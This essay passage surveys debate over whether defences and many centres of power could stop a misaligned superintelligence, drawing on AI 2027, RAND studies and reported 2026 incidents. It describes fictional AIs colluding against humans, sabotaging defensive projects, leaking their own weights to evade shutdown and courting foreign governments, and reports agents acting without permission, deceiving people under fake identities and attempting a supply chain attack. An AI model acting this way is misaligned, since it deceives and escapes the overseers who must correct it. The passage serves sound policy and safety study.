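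In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts for the sake of argument that superhuman AI arrives on schedule, but objects to the scenario's last steps. He points out that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, although the scenario also includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

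Buterin gives rough figures for disease. Better air might cut transmission fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so the combined 18-fold reduction would bring that number down to one or less, and an outbreak dies out when it falls below one. An engineered disease might spread more easily than measles, and Consensus-1 releases a dozen at once. But Buterin's argument doesn't require a perfect defence, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has much to lose, and a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

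Such defences would work only if Consensus-1 did not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, could not hack all their defences at once, and did not control information so thoroughly that nobody wanted to prepare. Buterin thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on whether governments all buy their security systems from one company.

Buterin is more optimistic than most specialists about defending against hacking. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would have an advantage for a while, but developers with similar tools could eventually remove the flaws before releasing their software. Project Glasswing, which gave software maintainers early access to Claude Mythos Preview, was a small step in this direction, though it depended on a developer that chose to help. Buterin also wants people to have their own AI systems to check what other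 AIs tell them, as a defence against manipulation. If there isn't time to equip everyone, equipping politicians, officials and key programmers might be enough. He concludes that defence is unrealistic mainly when one actor gets far ahead, and therefore favours spreading the technology.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replied that in the race ending nobody learns in time how to make AI loyal to anyone. The most capable designers of filters and checkers would be Agent-5 and its descendants. They could visibly fund defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them. Kokotajlo accepted that a friendly rival AI could foil any particular attack, but thought one six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI could find a strategy the weaker one had missed.

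Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. In 2026 the leading three were at least that close, judging by their public models. But at least one would also need a trustworthy AI, and he expects that making AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. He conceded that real events would probably be messier than the scenario. He agreed with Buterin that building a single dominant AI is not the only way forward, and would prefer international regulation.

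Tom Davidson thought six months was less of a handicap than Kokotajlo suggested, because an AI takeover and the building of physical defences would both take years. He also proposed that employees could check for sabotage by asking their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and asking human experts for their own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo answered that people would disagree about what the omission meant, much as they now disagree about AI companies' motives, and that too few would be convinced. Lukas Finnveden replied that it would be much harder for an AI to ignore its whole company than it is for OpenAI to ignore a few campaigners. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a different situation, but said he had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI.

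Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the people in charge would become suspicious early enough to build defences. Even if they could build them, they might not bother. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, asked in the same discussion why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged.

### Many states but few kinds of AI

Buterin's argument depends on the second-strongest AI siding with humans. Finnveden thinks that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Having many AI systems would not protect humans in that case.

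GideonF, another participant in the discussion, was less sure that the AIs would collude. Three AIs that shared the future's resources equally would get a third each, but humans might offer 80% to one that helped them defeat the other two. If the AI cares only about its expected share, it should accept the humans' offer if that deal is at least 42% as likely to succeed as the deal with the other AIs (one third divided by 0.8). Humans could thus be much less reliable than the other AIs and still make the better offer. Thane Ruthenis objected that humans could not enforce any such bargain, and that the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them. Finnveden doubted that humanity would credibly offer so much, but agreed that collusion was not certain.

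The AIs must also be able to trust each other. In *AI 2027* they manage this by designing Consensus-1 together and letting it gradually replace them both. If one cheats when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight 30% of its own computers as well as all of its rival's. This works only if the AIs can build a successor with exactly the goals they choose, which OpenBrain's researchers failed to do. If the AIs can't do it either, they will have to rely on cruder threats and promises, and humans will have more chances to divide them.

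A world with many centres of human power can still depend on very few AI systems. If 190 governments all took advice from copies of Agent-5, they would still have separate armies and laws, but a single adviser could mislead all of them. More developers would help only if their systems failed for different reasons, and a commenter called abramdemski pointed out that even hundreds of companies would be training AI with similar methods and data.

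Suppose that five developers each have a 20% chance of building a trustworthy AI. At least one will succeed about 67% of the time if their chances are independent, but only 20% of the time if they all use the same method and succeed or fail together. The polycentric objection depends on whether some centre with enough power to resist also has advisers, human or artificial, that it can safely trust.

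### Countries that shelter a rogue AI

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the story by giving OpenBrain two American rivals that are only a month behind. The competition helps humans because one rival, Elaris Labs, builds a trustworthy AI. The government has this AI and Agent-4 examine each other. The results are ambiguous, but the president decides that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

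Agent-4 benefits from the world being divided into many countries. Before the United States shuts it down, it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy, and the copy allies with the leading Chinese AI. Later, Agent-4 publishes its weights and contacts leaders in several dozen countries, claiming that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. The United States offers governments computing power and access to the trustworthy AI if they accept inspections of their data centers. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4 instead. Agent-4 gains access to many of their weapons, partly by hacking and partly because frightened leaders hand over control.

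In this scenario, some independent states host the captor, whereas the polycentric objection treats such states as obstacles to it. They accept a dangerous ally because they already fear someone else more, as the Tlaxcalans did when they helped Cortés. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner eventually estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, and they settle for a deal in which they leave the Earth alone in return for three quarters of the rest of the universe.

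Kokotajlo found this ending a little too fast and optimistic, but said similar things happen quite often in his team's exercises. The scenario's author also considers a breakdown of the deal and a world war plausible, but chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to model.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published another scenario, *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A. In it the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They intervene before any AI has captured a government, while both states can still trust their own judgement. But the project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave as they naturally would. Plan A therefore describes a way to avoid the race ending but gives little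 reason to think that governments would take it.

One critic in the online discussion of Plan A argued that regulating giant data centers would not be enough if researchers found a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. Others answered that the plan also tries to slow such discoveries. If the plan failed to slow them, far more actors could build dangerous AI, and inspectors would have far more places to search.

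China's position in 2026 also differed from the race ending, in which it falls behind and begs for a treaty. Hajdari (2026) reported in July, in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, that China was closing the gap, betting on open-source models and building a rival governance body, while employees of American laboratories wanted Washington to help pace the race.

### What a worldwide response could do

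Suppose that governments do notice a rogue AI and agree to fight it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND asks what they could do if the AI had already spread across the world's computers. He considers three possibilities:

- *Electromagnetic pulse.* Nuclear weapons exploded high above the Earth could damage electronics over a wide area. Covering a large country would take many explosions, some equipment would survive, and the pulse would also wreck the power and communications that people need.
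- *Shutting down the internet.* No single switch exists. Governments and network operators in many countries would have to act together, and copies of the AI on disconnected machines would keep running.
- *Fighting AI with AI.* Specialised programs could hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power, but their makers might lose control of them too.

Vermeer finds none of these dependable, and all could do serious harm. This is one researcher's assessment of a worst case, based on existing technical knowledge rather than trials. It has little bearing on an AI that is still confined to one company's data centers, where cutting the power might be enough.

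The study also shows a drawback of having many centres of power. A network that no government controls is as hard for defenders to switch off as it is for a captor to seize. A few countries that refused to join a shutdown could keep the AI running, as Agent-4's hosts do.

RAND has also studied earlier stages of an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Elika Somani and colleagues, divides the response into detecting the problem, escalating it to people with authority, and containing it. They found gaps at each stage, including the lack of an agreed definition of loss of control. Without one, a company and a government could look at the same evidence, as OpenBrain's committee did, and disagree about whether there is an emergency.

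### What players do in exercises

The AI Futures Project has not published systematic results from its exercises, but other organisers have. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions, held over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies as AI becomes more powerful. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Races between the teams were destabilising, cybersecurity was often crucial, and unexpected crises could completely change a game's direction.

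These findings support both sides. Players try to cooperate when they see a danger, which suggests *AI 2027* may underestimate other governments' will to act. But fragile agreements may not hold back an AI or a usurper with time to undermine them. The evidence comes from facilitators' observations, not controlled comparisons, and the game's designers decided in advance which technologies were possible. Players also know they are in a game about AI risk, so they are probably quicker to suspect AI than a real cabinet would be.

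RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025) concerns a problem closer to late detection. Participants played senior American national security officials facing large cyberattacks whose source was unclear. Their preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. Threatening a foreign state makes sense if it ordered the attack, but is useless or dangerous if an AI is acting on its own. RAND recommended better ways to analyse such incidents quickly, as well as plans to keep essential services running.

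The players represented only one government, so the exercise could not show whether other governments would believe its account. That would matter after a real capture, because if an American AI attacked several countries, their governments would first have to decide whether the US government was the attacker, another victim or already under the AI's control. An exercise with several national teams could test this by giving them different evidence, having an AI secretly advise some of them, and measuring how long they took to agree on who was responsible.

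### Readiness in 2026

Some real incidents have tested people's ability to respond. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) describes a report by Britain's AI Security Institute on AI agents that acted without permission during cybersecurity tests. In 122 runs with seven models, the institute counted 19 such actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included an attempted software supply chain attack and the use of a fake identity to deceive people. On July 28 the institute detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet users are, and contained the incident in an hour.

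OpenAI showed that it could stop its own most advanced work. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet, and a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

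Thirty-five seconds is fast enough to interrupt many attacks. But in that time, each copy of the fictional Agent-4, working at 50 times human speed, would do about 29 minutes of human work, and 300,000 copies would together do more than 70 working years. The delay before anyone gives the order is likely to matter more. In the same fictional scenario, OpenBrain's committee had weeks of warnings and decided not to stop.

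Both responses also took place inside an organisation that controlled its own computers and wanted to stop the AI. They are good evidence that an uncaptured organisation can contain an incident it notices, but they don't show that outsiders could contain one inside a captured organisation. Whoever captured OpenAI would control its halt system, and that system would not stop copies of a model running elsewhere.

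Government measures in 2026 mostly show intent. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva security policy centre GCSP, describes an executive order President Trump signed in June. The order tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. Testing could reveal some dangers, but the framework is tied to release, so a company could presumably use a model internally for months without triggering it. The same gap keeps Britain uninformed in *AI 2027*.

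In September the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, urged American and Chinese officials to discuss loss of control at a meeting later that month. It saw signs that such talks might be possible, but did not expect a treaty.

On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses of AI, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The compact is only a proposal and gives no government the power to stop a model in another country, but disclosure could give other governments earlier warning. In both of the AI Futures Project's stories about Agent-4, the public first learns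 of the danger from a leak to a newspaper.
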